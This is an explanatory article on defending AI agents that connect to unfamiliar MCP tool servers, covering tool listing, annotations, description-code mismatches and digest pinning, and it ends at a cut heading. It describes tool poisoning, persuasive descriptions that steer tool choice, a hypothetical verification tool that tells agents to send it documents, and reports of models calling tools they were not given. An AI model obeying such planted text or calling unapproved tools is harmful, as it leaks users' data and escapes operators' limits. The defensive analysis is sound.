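# Listing tools and verifying their behaviour as defences for agents that use unfamiliar tool servers

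## What does an agent know about a tool server it has never used?

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software that lets the model act. The model only produces text, so it has to request a tool to read a file, query a database or send a message. Another program, often from a third party, runs the tool and returns the result. A *tool server* is a program that offers tools to agents over a shared protocol, and an agent can connect to one that neither it nor its user has used before.

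The agent has to decide how far to rely on tools whose code it cannot read, with little to go on besides the server author's description of each tool. It can make two kinds of check first. In *capability enumeration*, the agent or the software around it fetches the full list of tools and examines it before using any of them. Alternatively, the agent can ask a *verification tool*, which is a tool or service that answers questions about whether another tool behaves as its author describes. How much either check can achieve depends on what information the first connection transmits.

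Most of the evidence on this comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to Granados's *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP development kits. The current revision, according to the protocol's versioning page, is 2026-07-28, named for the date of the last change that broke compatibility with earlier versions.

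### The first connection

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three kinds of program. The *host* is the application that runs the model, connects to tool servers and carries out the model's tool calls. The host contains one *client* for each server, which handles messages to and from that server alone. The *server* may be a process on the user's machine or a remote service. The host keeps the full conversation and, by design, a server should receive only the context it needs. This protection is partial because the model writes the arguments of each call and can include anything it has read.

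In revisions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) up to 2025-11-25, client and server begin with a handshake, exchanging `initialize` messages before doing anything else. The 2026-07-28 revision removed the handshake. Every request now carries its own protocol version and a list of the protocol features that the client supports, and the server accepts or rejects each request separately (Model Context Protocol, *Versioning and Compatibility*, 2026). The handshake is still in use, however. A client that supports both old and new revisions falls back to `initialize` when it meets an older server, and Anthropic was still rolling out support for the new revision across its products on the day of release. The change makes little difference to whether an agent can trust a server, because the handshake settled versions and features and never tested whether the server's description of its tools was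 true.

Under the current revision, a first connection runs as follows.

1. **Discovery, which is optional.** The client may send a `server/discover` request. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026), the server replies with the protocol versions it supports, its "capabilities", usually its name and version, and sometimes free-text instructions for the model. "Capabilities" in this message means protocol features, such as the fact that the server offers tools at all. In the more useful sense, a *capability* is one operation that an agent can invoke, together with what the server declares about it. The server reports its own name, nobody verifies it, and the specification tells clients not to rely on it for security decisions.
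2. **Listing.** The client sends `tools/list`, and the server returns a list of its tools with the details of each. A long list arrives in pages. If the reply contains a `nextCursor` value, the client has to ask again, and a client that stops at the first page has not enumerated the tools. The reply also includes a hint about how long the client may treat the list as fresh, which is five minutes in the specification's own example.
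3. **Text for the model.** The host places the tools' names, descriptions and input formats in the model's context, where the model reads them as it reads everything else. Documentation for the Model Context Protocol's C# kit suggests that a client might also include the server's instructions in the system prompt, the standing text in which an application gives the model its orders. Sentences by a stranger can therefore end up beside sentences by the operator.
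4. **The call.** The model picks a tool and writes the arguments. The client sends both in a `tools/call` request, the server runs its code, and the host passes the result to the model.

At the fourth step, the server may return a request for more input instead of a result, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool whose input format lists only a location, but which responds by asking for the user's GitHub username. This request is harmless, and the user can decline it, but it shows that a server may ask for information beyond the tool's declared inputs.

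The rules for listing allow a server's set of tools to change over time and to vary with the caller's permissions, but the set must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of other requests. Enumeration depends on this rule, because otherwise a server could show one list to an inspector and another to a customer. A client cannot tell from a single connection whether the server obeys it.

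### Who writes the declaration, and what holds the author to it

A tool's *declaration* is all the information the server provides about it in the list. The server's author writes every field, so it is more useful to ask what happens if a field is false. The Model Context Protocol specification defines the fields shown here, and the rule about icon addresses comes from the protocol's *Overview* (2026). A "schema" formally specifies which data fields a message contains and the required type of each.

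| Field | What it holds | What holds the author to it |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | The identifier that the model uses to request the tool | A call to an unknown name fails. Nothing ties the name to the behaviour, and two servers can use the same name |
| `title`, `icons` (optional) | A display name and pictures for the user | Clients must refuse unsafe icon addresses. Nothing checks whether the title fits the tool |
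| `description` | An account of the tool in ordinary language | Nothing |
| `inputSchema` | The arguments that the tool accepts | The schema must be valid, and the server must validate its inputs. Nothing governs what the server does with them afterwards |
| `outputSchema` (optional) | The structure of the results | The server must conform to it, and the client should check |
| `annotations` (optional) | Hints about the tool's effects | Nothing. Clients must treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server |

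A client can check only the form of what a server sends. For example, a weather tool's output schema may require numbers for temperature and humidity and text for conditions. A server that invents all three values passes validation as long as they have the right types.

The protocol requires a client to exclude a tool from the list in one case. When client and server communicate over HTTP, the tool's author can mark an argument so that the client copies its value into a message header, where intermediaries on the network can read it. If the mark breaks the formatting rules, the client must reject the tool. The protocol does not require clients to reject tools with false descriptions, and its designers had little choice, since a client can recognise a malformed header name by looking at it but would need knowledge of the code to recognise a false description. The Model Context Protocol specification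 describes tools as arbitrary code execution and states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

*Annotations* need more attention than the other optional fields because hosts use them to decide when to interrupt the user. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that does not modify its environment. `destructiveHint` marks one that may destroy something rather than only add to it, and `idempotentHint` marks one that has no further effect when called again with the same arguments. `openWorldHint` marks a tool that deals with an open world of outside entities, as a web search tool does and a tool for the agent's own memory does not. If a tool's author omits the hints, the defaults describe the worst case, a tool that modifies its environment, may destroy something, is unsafe to repeat and deals with outside entities. According to a March 2026 post by the Model Context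 Protocol (2026) maintainers, the most common use of these hints is to drive confirmation prompts. For example, a client might approve a read-only tool automatically but show a dialog before a destructive one.

While the maintainers were reviewing the proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by agreeing that every annotation is a hint, that clients treat hints as untrusted by default, and that each client decides how much weight to give them based on what it knows about the server. The formal schema, as the Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28* reproduces it for Python developers, is closer to Hosmer's position and includes a note that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations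 from untrusted servers.

Hosmer's position seems the stronger one for unfamiliar servers, and following it has only a small drawback. A client that discards a stranger's hints falls back on pessimistic default assumptions, so it shows some unnecessary confirmation prompts for tools whose hints were accurate. However, the same Model Context Protocol post reports that most clients treat installation itself as the sign of trust and make no finer distinction. They therefore fully trust a read-only hint from an unknown author as soon as a user installs the server, which is when the user knows least about it.

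### When the declaration and the behaviour differ

A *mismatch* is a difference between a tool's declaration and its behaviour, whether its cause is accident or design. The most careful definition comes from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. They treat a tool as a pair. The first member, D, is the text that the model reads: the name, the input schema and the description. The second member, C, is the code. D claims some functionality, Φ_claim, and discloses some effects on the environment, Ψ_claim. C has an actual functionality, Φ_act, and actual effects, Ψ_act. The tool is inconsistent when

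`(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)`

Either the tool does a different job from the one in its description, or it has at least one effect that the description omits.

The formula is stricter about functionality than about effects. Functionality has to match the description exactly, so a tool that does less than described is as inconsistent as one that does more. Effects only have to fall within the disclosed set, so an author can warn that a tool may write to disk without creating an inconsistency if it never does. This is sensible because an unnecessary warning rarely hurts anyone, but it leaves a loophole. A description that disclosed every conceivable effect would meet the requirement for effects without giving the model any useful information about them.

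Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven types, the first four about functionality and the last three about effects. They illustrate all seven with variations on one file-search tool.

| Type | Description that the model reads | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed functionality | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches local files only |
| Undeclared functionality | "Search local files by name" | Searches cloud storage as well and merges the results |
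| Misclaimed functionality | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the local file of that name |
| Ambiguous functionality | "Process local files" | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | Builds an index of the whole disk, then searches |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name" | Opens the search folder's permissions to every user, then searches |
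| Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Searches, and uploads the query to a remote server |

These faults cause harm at different moments. Overclaiming distorts the choice of tool, since a model that compares descriptions will prefer a tool described as doing more over one described accurately. Ambiguity also distorts the choice, even without a false statement, because the model has to guess what "process" covers. A misclaimed tool does its harm on the first call, and the harm may be obvious afterwards. The last three types are harder to notice because each involves a *side effect*, a change or a flow of data that a call causes and that need not appear in the response. If the user asks for a search and the tool returns correct results, a model that judges the tool by its response has no reason to suspect a side effect.

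Classifying mismatches by type requires judgement. Resource use counts as a fault only above a threshold that the formula leaves open, and a data flow counts as leakage only when the data are sensitive and the destination is external. The types can also overlap. A tool that secretly searches cloud storage has to send the file name to the cloud, so what Shi and colleagues class as undeclared functionality may also involve data leakage. The definition still holds, but two competent reviewers could classify the same tool differently, which makes counts by type less reliable than the overall count.

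Their definition of D includes the name, the input schema and the description, because the model sees those when it plans, but it leaves out the annotations. A host may skip a confirmation prompt because of a read-only hint, so a false hint can do as much harm as a false sentence in the description. It makes sense to count a false hint as a mismatch too, along with an output schema that the results do not follow.

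### Honest error and deceit

Shi and colleagues record inconsistencies regardless of the developer's intentions, and they found them in about one tool in ten. Many of the causes they describe are mundane. A developer changes the code and forgets to update the description, or documents the main function but omits a default setting. One of their examples is a tool described as a plain weather query, whose code also stores the city in a usage history, updates a user profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have meant only to improve later recommendations, but the user's location history is still stored in someone else's database.

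In other cases, an author deliberately writes a misleading description to make a tool look safer or more capable than it is. This is related to *tool poisoning*, in which an attacker plants text in a tool's description or other metadata to steer the model, but the two can occur separately. A poisoned description may match the tool's code and still manipulate the model, and an outdated description can mislead the model without any attacker being involved.

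A single observed mismatch seldom reveals whether the developer was careless or dishonest, since code that uploads a query looks much the same either way. A careless developer has no reason to hide the fault, so it stays visible in the code and tends to recur whenever the tool runs under the same conditions. A dishonest developer who expects an inspection can write code that behaves well when it detects a test, or supply a verification tool that approves the others. A check's success at finding honest errors is therefore weak evidence that it would find deliberate ones.

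### An invented server with three tools

In a hypothetical example, an operator installs an unfamiliar server from an online catalogue, and it runs as a program on the user's machine. The server lists three tools.

- `search_files` has the description "Search local files by name". Its annotations mark it as read-only and closed-world. It returns correct matches, and it also uploads each query to a computer that the author controls.
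- `archive_file` has the description "Moves a file into the archive folder". Its annotations mark it as read-only. It moves the file.
- `verify_capability` takes the name of a tool and a statement about it, and replies whether the statement is true. It answers questions about the other two tools.

Suppose the user asks the agent to find a draft letter dismissing an employee, and the agent searches for the employee's surname and the word "dismissal". `search_files` finds the letter, but it also sends the query off the machine. This is what Shi and colleagues call data leakage, and the agent can't detect it from the declaration, whose parts are consistent with one another. The upload certainly makes the closed-world hint false. Whether it also makes the read-only hint false is debatable, because that depends on whether a remote log file counts as part of the tool's "environment".

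`archive_file`, by contrast, has an accurate description, so it is consistent under Shi and colleagues' formula. But its declaration contradicts itself, because the description is of a tool that moves files and the annotation marks it as read-only. A host that automatically approves read-only tools would let it rearrange the user's documents without asking. An author could easily introduce this contradiction by copying annotations from one tool to the next, and anyone who reads both fields can see it.

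A check is *self-verification* when the party being checked supplies the answer or the evidence. If an agent uses `verify_capability` to ask whether `search_files` is local and read-only, the answer comes from the same author who declared that it was.

### What the agent, the operator and a registry can inspect

The agent's model has the least information. It receives the tool names, descriptions and input schemas that the host gives it, possibly the server's instructions, and the results of any calls it makes. It can compare these with each other and with its general knowledge. It cannot inspect the server's code, and it may not see the annotations unless the host includes them. In the invented server, a model without the annotations could not notice what is wrong with `archive_file`.

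The operator, the person or organisation that runs the host, can learn more. The host receives every field of every declaration and can record every message. When the server runs locally, the operator also has the program, and can read its source if the author supplied it in readable form, or run it in isolation and watch which files and network addresses it touches. During such a run, the upload by `search_files` would show up as a connection to an unexplained address. The operator can't inspect a remote server this way. The call has to send it the query as an argument anyway, and whatever the server does with the query next happens on somebody else's machine.

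Users inspect tool calls less than the designers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) hoped. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, and that clients show the inputs before sending them. But in March 2026 the MCP maintainers knew of no client that displayed annotations in its approval prompts. A user asked to approve a call to `search_files` sees a plausible name and query, and has no particular reason to refuse.

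A *registry* is a catalogue where authors publish servers for others to find. It can ask for a server's source code before listing it, so that one examination can benefit everyone who installs the server. Shi and colleagues recommend that registries compare descriptions with code at this stage, before any agent has connected. However, the registry can examine only what the author submits. If users download the server as a package, the registry can distribute the same files it examined, though the author may publish a different version later. If the server is a remote service, the author can submit one program and run another, and the registry can't directly inspect the machine that runs the tools.

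## What can listing the tools reveal before any of them is called?

Listing a server's tools requires no source code or test calls, so an operator can do it as easily for a remote service as for a program on the user's own machine. The list shows only what the server's author has declared. An operator can use it to find tools whose declarations have gaps, contradict themselves or describe more power than the task needs, but not to detect a false declaration that is complete and consistent.

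### The procedure

The operator or the host should examine the list before the acting model (the model that will do the user's task) reads any of it, because the list's text can influence a model.

1. Fetch every page of the list, and connect with the account that the agent will use, because the tools on offer can depend on the caller's permissions.
2. Compare the list with the tools that the server's documentation or registry entry would lead one to expect. An extra tool needs an explanation.
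3. Look for shared names, both within the list and between this server and every other server connected to the same host. Near-duplicates count too.
4. Look for gaps, such as a tool without a description, an argument that nobody has explained, or a schema so open that it accepts anything.
5. Test the annotations against the descriptions. A read-only hint conflicts with a verb such as "move", "delete" or "send", and a closed-world hint conflicts with a description of a web search.
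6. Compare the declared powers with what the task needs, and offer the model only the tools that it needs.

A program can do most of the first four steps by comparing strings and schemas. The last two need a person or a language model to understand the descriptions.

Reading a server's tool list is usually quick. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes a survey of 1,470 servers from two public registries, excluding duplicates, empty servers and servers that would not start. Most offered four tools or fewer, which a person can read in a few minutes. The largest offered 256, and each of the next ten offered more than 100, so an operator who connects to one of those will need software to read the list. Trimming such a list also helps the agent work accurately, since models tend to choose less well from a long list. Microsoft cites OpenAI's advice to developers to aim for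 fewer than 20 functions at a time.

### The invented server, examined

When an operator applies the procedure to the invented server with three tools, `archive_file` fails at the fifth step because its read-only hint contradicts its description. If the host relies on such hints, the operator should override this one or withhold the tool. If the host ignores hints from unfamiliar servers, the contradiction does not affect which calls need approval, but it still shows that the author did not check the two fields against each other. The sixth step would remove `archive_file` anyway for a user who only wants to find a letter.

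`search_files` passes every step. An operator would expect a file server to have a search tool, the description is clear, the hints are consistent with it, and the task requires the tool. All of this evidence comes from the tool's author, who left out the upload. The closest thing to a warning is the input schema, which shows that the agent will send the tool text chosen by the model, but every search tool receives such text. The schema also doesn't show what else the program reads once it is running on the user's machine.

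The second step might draw attention to `verify_capability`, because a file server has no obvious need for a tool for verifying its other tools. The tool's declaration shows what kind of question it accepts, but the list can't show whether its answers are true.

### How good are the declarations that authors actually write?

Two large studies have examined real tool declarations for "smells", software engineers' term for signs of poor workmanship that may or may not cause a failure. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) sent a `tools/list` request to each of 103 servers from earlier research. They collected the declarations of 856 tools, the same material that a client receives when it lists a server's tools.

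Three language models from different developers scored every description from 1 to 5 on six criteria. A description had a smell on a criterion if the models' average score was below 3. For example, the description of `airbnb_search` scored 3, 2 and 3 for clarity of purpose, an average of about 2.7, so its purpose counted as unclear.

| Smell | Share of the 856 tools |
|---|---|
| The description does not state the tool's limitations | 89.8% |
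| It gives no adequate guidance on when or how to use the tool | 89.3% |
| It does not explain the arguments | 84.3% |
| It is too short or incomplete for the tool | 79.1% |
| Its examples are missing or poor | 77.9% |
| It does not make the tool's purpose clear | 56.0% |

Of the tools, 97.1% had at least one smell. The three models agreed well on five of the criteria and moderately on the sixth, the quality of the examples. Their agreement makes the scores repeatable, but it doesn't establish that the criteria measure anything about safety. Hasan and colleagues judged whether the text would help a model use the tools effectively, not whether it was true. One low-scoring description, for PayPal's `create_invoice`, is "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." It may well be accurate, but it scores badly because it leaves so much out.

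A smell this common is almost useless as a warning. If 97% of harmless tools have one, finding a smell would raise the odds of harm by only about 3%, even if every harmful tool had one too. A description with no smells is hardly more informative, because a dishonest author can write four careful sentences as easily as an honest one, and has more reason to. A vague description is a good reason to restrict what the tool can do until someone finds out more, but it isn't evidence that the author is hiding something.

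Tool listings are also worth reading when a well-known organisation maintains the server. Organisations such as GitHub, PayPal and Microsoft maintained 23 of the servers, and independent developers maintained the other 80. Hasan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on any criterion, although with only 23 official servers they could have missed a modest one.

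The second study, *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), is much larger, covering 10,831 servers from public platforms as of March 2025. The researchers also had access to more information, since they extracted each tool's code along with its description. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to look for problems in each pair, and they sorted the problems into 18 categories. An operator who has just the list could find only some of these problems.

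| Fault | Cases | Could an operator see it from the list alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tool name | 7,894 | Only by comparing several servers |
| Confusing description of the function | 3,572 | Yes |
| Wrong meaning given for an argument | 3,449 | Only if the schema contradicts it |
| No description of the returned values | 3,093 | Yes |
| No indication of when to use the tool | 2,972 | Yes |
| No description of an argument | 1,285 | Yes |
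| Undeclared behaviour | 931 | No |
| Missing side effects | 773 | No |
| Description of behaviour that does not exist | 572 | No |

The faults that matter most for safety are mainly in the rows marked "No". `search_files` has the same fault as the 773 cases of missing side effects, which Wang and colleagues could find only because they had the code. The counts can't reliably be converted into rates for individual tools, because the study compares them with the number of servers, many of which offer several tools, and because a single small model assigned the labels. They do show which faults were more common when the protocol was only a few months old.

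### Tools that share a name

Repeated names come first in that table because developers choose generic ones, such as `read_file` or `get_data`. A generic name causes trouble only when a host connects to two servers that both use it, because a model requests a tool by its name. Microsoft found name collisions between 775 tools in its survey. The most common was `search`, which 32 servers offered. `search_files`, the name of the dishonest tool in the invented example, appeared eight times.

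Suppose the user already has a trustworthy file server with its own `search_files`, and then installs the invented server. Both tools have plausible descriptions, but one of them uploads the query. According to Microsoft, the protocol has no formal namespaces (prefixes that keep identical names apart), so each host must find its own solution. OpenAI's kit for building agents stops with an error when two tools share a name. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, adds a unique prefix to each tool's name.

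Stopping with an error is inconvenient but safe. Adding the server's name as a prefix keeps both tools available and ensures that a request reaches the server the model chose. The model still has to choose correctly, though, and the prefix identifies the server only by name, which can be misleading. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, point out that an attacker can register a server under a name close to a well-known one, such as `github-mcp` in place of `github`. Every call to that server's tools would then include the misleading name.

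Near-duplicate names cause a milder version of the same problem. Microsoft lists more than twenty names for tools related to web search, including `web_search`, `websearch`, `search_web` and `search-web`. No software will report these as a collision, and a model may call one tool in place of another. This is one of the few hazards that listing the tools can remove completely, because the operator can find near-duplicates from their names alone and disable the redundant tools.

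### What a schema leaves unstated

Schemas look like the most dependable part of a declaration, because a program can check a message against them without interpreting prose. *Bounded Capabilities for Agent Tool Interfaces* (Pelov, 2026) examines how much a client can conclude from them, based on the 2025-11-25 revision of MCP. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper with no official standing that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. It proposes no remedy, but its analysis of the gaps is useful.

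Pelov calls a capability "bounded" when schemas fully describe its inputs, outputs and errors, so that a program can decide whether a call or result conforms. MCP does not require tools to be bounded. A tool's input schema can be `{"type": "object"}`, which permits any collection of named values. The tool can also omit an output schema and leave everything else to prose, and still fully comply with the protocol.

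A developer can't declare that a strict tool's schemas are complete, and a client can't require such a declaration. When a field is absent, the client can't tell whether it doesn't apply or the developer didn't specify it. A tool without an output schema, for example, might return nothing of interest or pages of unpredictable text. An automated policy that reads the list therefore has to assume that any tool's schemas may be incomplete.

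An operator could refuse any tool with an open schema. This would make calls easier to check and logs easier to audit, but it would also exclude some legitimate tools, including open-ended ones such as question answering. It would do little against a dishonest author. `search_files` could have a strict schema that accepts one piece of text and returns a list of file paths, and the upload would not violate it. Pelov states explicitly that boundedness describes the interface and does not make the side effects predictable. A schema also provides no independent evidence that the tool conforms to it, since the author who declares the schema also runs the tool.

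Tool declarations specify errors less well than successful results. When an MCP tool fails, the server returns a result with an `isError` flag and a plain-language message, which the model is supposed to read and act on. Pelov notes that the declaration has no place for stable error codes or for stating whether a call is safe to retry, whether it partly succeeded or what side effects it has already had. If `archive_file` fails halfway, it may have copied the letter into the archive without removing the original, or removed the original without finishing the copy. In either case, the agent cannot learn from the tool list whether to try again.

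Microsoft's survey suggests that servers often fail to set the one error flag they have. Its researchers called tools automatically and collected 5,983 results without an error flag. GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of them, about 59%, described an error in their text. The proportion may be higher than in normal use, because many servers require a login that the researchers didn't have. A host that relies on the flag to detect failures would still miss many of them. Some of the messages were also unhelpful, such as an academic search tool's "Please retry with 0 or fewer IDs."

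### Calls to tools that are not on the list

Listing the tools limits what an agent can do only if the host blocks calls to tools the model wasn't given. Piotr Czapla discovered this while using an interactive programming environment, as he recounts in *The Unauthorized Tool Call Problem* (Czapla, 2026). A Claude 4.5 model requested a function called `add_msg` that he had not given it and made up the arguments. The call worked and added a new note to his document.

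The software had kept a short list of tools that the model received and a much larger set of functions that the program could run. When the model called a function by name, the software looked up the name in the larger set. Czapla shows that the same thing can happen with MCP. He gave a Claude Sonnet model access to only the tool on GitHub's server that lists reported issues, but the model called a different tool, `get_me`, and obtained his email address.

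It is hard to say how often this occurs. In the main demonstration, Czapla switched off the check that his software now includes, and he had to word the request carefully. Claude Opus 4.6 called a forbidden function with one wording, but declined when he added an exclamation mark to the same request. He reports that models nearly always decline, and that he could also produce such calls with Gemini and Grok models. Refusals that can depend on a punctuation mark are not a reliable safeguard, even if they happen most of the time, because an attacker can keep trying wordings until one works.

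The remedy is a few lines of code in the host that compare each requested tool name with the approved list and refuse the call if the name is absent. Some model providers can enforce this earlier by restricting the model's output to valid tool names and arguments, and Czapla says OpenAI does so by default. He found Anthropic's equivalent feature less practical in early 2026 because it accepted at most 20 tools, and with 15 it took about a minute to prepare and doubled the response time. A check in the host has no such limits, and the operator can inspect it.

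Hosts in everyday use have had a related weakness. Li and Gao tested four of them, Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline, by comparing the tool that the model requested with the one that the host invoked. They tried three models wherever the host allowed it and ran each combination five times. Sometimes a model requested a tool that no longer existed and appeared only in the conversation history, and the hosts went ahead with the call. Li and Gao present these trials as proof that the failure can happen and do not estimate how often it does. As in Czapla's case, the cause is that the host acts on the model's request without checking the current list.

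A list can also be incomplete because a server may run functions that its author never declared, and reading every page of the list won't reveal them. The host's check on names helps here too, because it blocks a request for an undeclared function wherever the model got the name. But it can't block code that the server runs as part of a declared tool. The list may also change after the operator has approved it. Only 226 of the 1,470 servers in Microsoft's survey declared that they might change their tools, but Microsoft notes that a server can do so at any time, so an approval stays meaningful only if the current list is later compared with the approved one.

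The sixth step of the procedure depends on the same enforcement, because leaving `archive_file` out of the model's context only makes a call to it unlikely. The host has to reject any such call to prevent the tool from running.

### Is it safe to read the descriptions?

One objection to listing tools is that it exposes the agent to text that an attacker controls. A language model doesn't reliably separate information about a tool from instructions to itself, and tool poisoning exploits this. Li and Gao report that an attacker who controls only the declarations on one server can steer which tool a model calls and with what arguments, for instance to make it read a file of passwords. If another connected server has a programming flaw, the attacker's chosen arguments can exploit that too. The attack can therefore do harm through a legitimate tool, even if the agent never calls the poisoned one.

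This makes it unwise to ask the acting agent to list its tools and decide whether they are safe, because by then it has already read their descriptions. An attacker could even disguise a poisoned tool as a security measure. In the invented server, the description of `verify_capability` might instruct agents to call it before any other tool and to include the document they are working on. An agent told to check unfamiliar tools would have a reason to comply, which would send the document to the server's author.

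Descriptions can also influence a model without containing any instructions. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, found that certain edits to a tool's description can drastically increase how often models use it. Wang and colleagues measured a similar effect with honest text. They assembled ten groups of five real servers, where the servers in each group did the same job, and rewrote the descriptions of one server per group to meet their standard of quality. They replaced the tools' names with random identifiers so the names could not affect the result.

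GPT-4o-mini then chose the rewritten server for 72% of 1,000 requests, compared with 20% under an even split. The share ranged from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems. The experiment tested only one small model, and a newer one might weigh the options differently. But what the tools did stayed the same, so the whole advantage came from the writing. A dishonest author can gain the same advantage, and a scan for suspicious commands would find nothing, because a persuasive and well-organised description doesn't contain any.

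The objection is a good reason to keep the examination away from the acting model, but not to skip enumeration, because an agent that uses the tools has to receive some description of them anyway. Li and Gao take this approach with MCPInspect, a program that screens servers before a host connects to them. It checks that the links in a registry are valid, then analyses the declarations and the code. Among servers from four public registries, it identified 833 with exploitable programming flaws and 18 with suspicious descriptions. The low count of suspicious descriptions could mean that poisoned descriptions were rare or that the program missed most of them.

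An operator can arrange something similar without special software. Ordinary code can fetch the list and compare names, schemas and hints without being influenced by instructions in the descriptions. For steps that require understanding, the operator can use a second language model that has no tools or access to the user's data and must reply with one of a few fixed verdicts. An attacker may still trick this model into approving a bad tool, but the model can't open files or send messages, and its fixed replies can't carry the attacker's wording to the agent.

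The acting model still has to receive the approved description, unless the operator replaces it. Hasan and colleagues built a "router" that runs in the client and gives the model a substitute description without changing the server or its code. They built it for a different purpose, to test whether better descriptions improve an agent's work, and tried it with four models on tasks in six fields. The success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but the number of steps per task rose by a median of 67%, and the agent did worse in about one in six combinations of model and field. Shorter descriptions often performed as well as the full ones, and leaving out the examples caused no significant loss.

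These results suggest that an operator concerned about poisoning can use a short substitute description, though the extra steps and occasional losses make it worth testing on the actual task. They don't show that rewriting removes an attack, because Hasan and colleagues used a language model to expand the original descriptions, and a hidden instruction could survive that process or influence the model doing the rewriting. Writing a sentence or two from scratch would be safer. The operator also has to replace the explanations inside the input schema, where an attacker can hide instructions just as well, but can't change the argument names because the server expects them.

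## How can an operator tell that a tool has changed since it was approved?

An approval covers the declaration the operator read at the time. The agent may call the tool weeks later, after the server's author has rewritten the declaration, the code or both. Security engineers call this the gap between the time of check and the time of use. An operator can detect changes to the declaration by saving the approved version and comparing it with the current one, but this comparison won't detect a change to the code alone.

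### What the protocol does about changes

A `tools/call` request doesn't identify the declaration that the operator approved, so a client can't ask a server to run `archive_file` only if its declaration hasn't changed. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this gap. The server shows a harmless schema when the client lists the tools, to pass any filter, and then changes the parameters or their meaning before the call.

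The freshness hint that comes with each list doesn't prevent this. Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results* defines the hint as an estimate and allows a server to change its list before the time runs out. A host that reuses a list for the full five minutes may be relying on one that went out of date after one minute.

The protocol also has a message, `notifications/tools/list_changed`, that announces a change to the tool list but doesn't describe it, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the old one. Since the 2026-07-28 revision, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog, a client receives these notifications only if it opens a long-lived stream and asks for them. The specification then recommends ("SHOULD"), but does not require, that a server that has declared the `listChanged` feature send one. The previous revision made the same recommendation without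 the need for a subscription (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

The server's code sends the notification that its tool list has changed, so the operator relies on the party that made the change to report it. Model Context Protocol's *Notifications*, a guide for TypeScript developers, shows the single line of code that sends the notification when the development kit can't detect the change. A server's author can leave that line out deliberately or forget it. The notification covers only the list, so the server doesn't have to send one when a tool's code changes but its declaration stays the same.

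Some clients may not react even when a server notifies them that its tools have changed. *MCP*, a user's feature request on the forum of the code editor Cursor, reports that Cursor's command-line program ignores the notification until the session restarts. The notification is still convenient for learning about changes to an honest server, but an operator can't conclude anything from its absence.

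### Pinning `archive_file`

*Pinning* means recording a digest of an approved declaration or package and refusing any version whose digest differs. Suppose the operator has approved `archive_file` from the invented server as a tool that moves files, and has set the host to ignore its false read-only hint. The host can pin the declaration as follows.

1. **Put the declaration in canonical form.** The same data can arrive with its fields in a different order or with different spacing. A canonical form is one fixed way of writing it. Here the field names are in alphabetical order, with no spaces between fields:

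   `{"annotations":{"readOnlyHint":true},"description":"Moves a file into the archive folder","inputSchema":{"properties":{"path":{"type":"string"}},"required":["path"],"type":"object"},"name":"archive_file"}`

2. **Compute a digest.** A function such as SHA-256 turns this text into a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different string, and finding another text with the same digest is computationally infeasible.
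3. **Store the digest with the approval.** The record should also include the server's address and, for a local server, the command that starts it.
4. **Recompute before use.** The host repeats the first two steps whenever it fetches the list, before the model reads any of it.
5. **Compare.** If the digests match, the host offers the tool to the model. If they differ, it withholds the tool and either refuses all calls to it or shows the operator the old and new versions. A tool with no stored digest is new and needs its own approval.

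Descriptions have to be put into canonical form in exactly the same way each time a digest is computed. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared stored digests of server descriptions with new ones and found 781 differences. Of these, 34 were false alarms, because the program that stored the digests had stripped surrounding whitespace and the program that checked them had not.

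Suppose the author changes the description to "Moves a file to the archive folder". The meaning is the same, but the digest is different, so the host withholds the tool. The host would also withhold it if the author corrected the false read-only hint, even though that would be an improvement. Somebody has to read the new text, because a changed digest doesn't show whether the author fixed the wording or added a hidden instruction.

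The author could instead leave the declaration alone and change the code so that `archive_file` uploads a copy of each file before moving it. The declaration's digest would still match, so the host would make the call. Pinning the declaration therefore doesn't detect this change, which is the more harmful of the two.

For a local server, the operator can also pin the package that contains the code. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) recommends that clients record the package digests and server addresses they first encounter and tell the user if any of them change. Pinning is often possible, since 73.1% of version records in Kraishan's copy of the official MCP registry list a downloadable package. But if a package installs other packages without fixing their versions, the code that runs can change while the package's digest stays the same. Kraishan estimates that about 2.8% of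 the servers whose code was available have such a dependency.

An operator can't compute a digest of code on somebody else's machine, so package pinning doesn't work for remote servers. Even a pinned local package may start returning different responses, for example because it passes requests to an outside service that has changed. In both cases, pinning the declaration still keeps new declaration text from reaching the model. If the host gives the model its stored copy of the approved declaration, the model won't see any changes the server makes after the comparison.

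### An approval that outlived its subject

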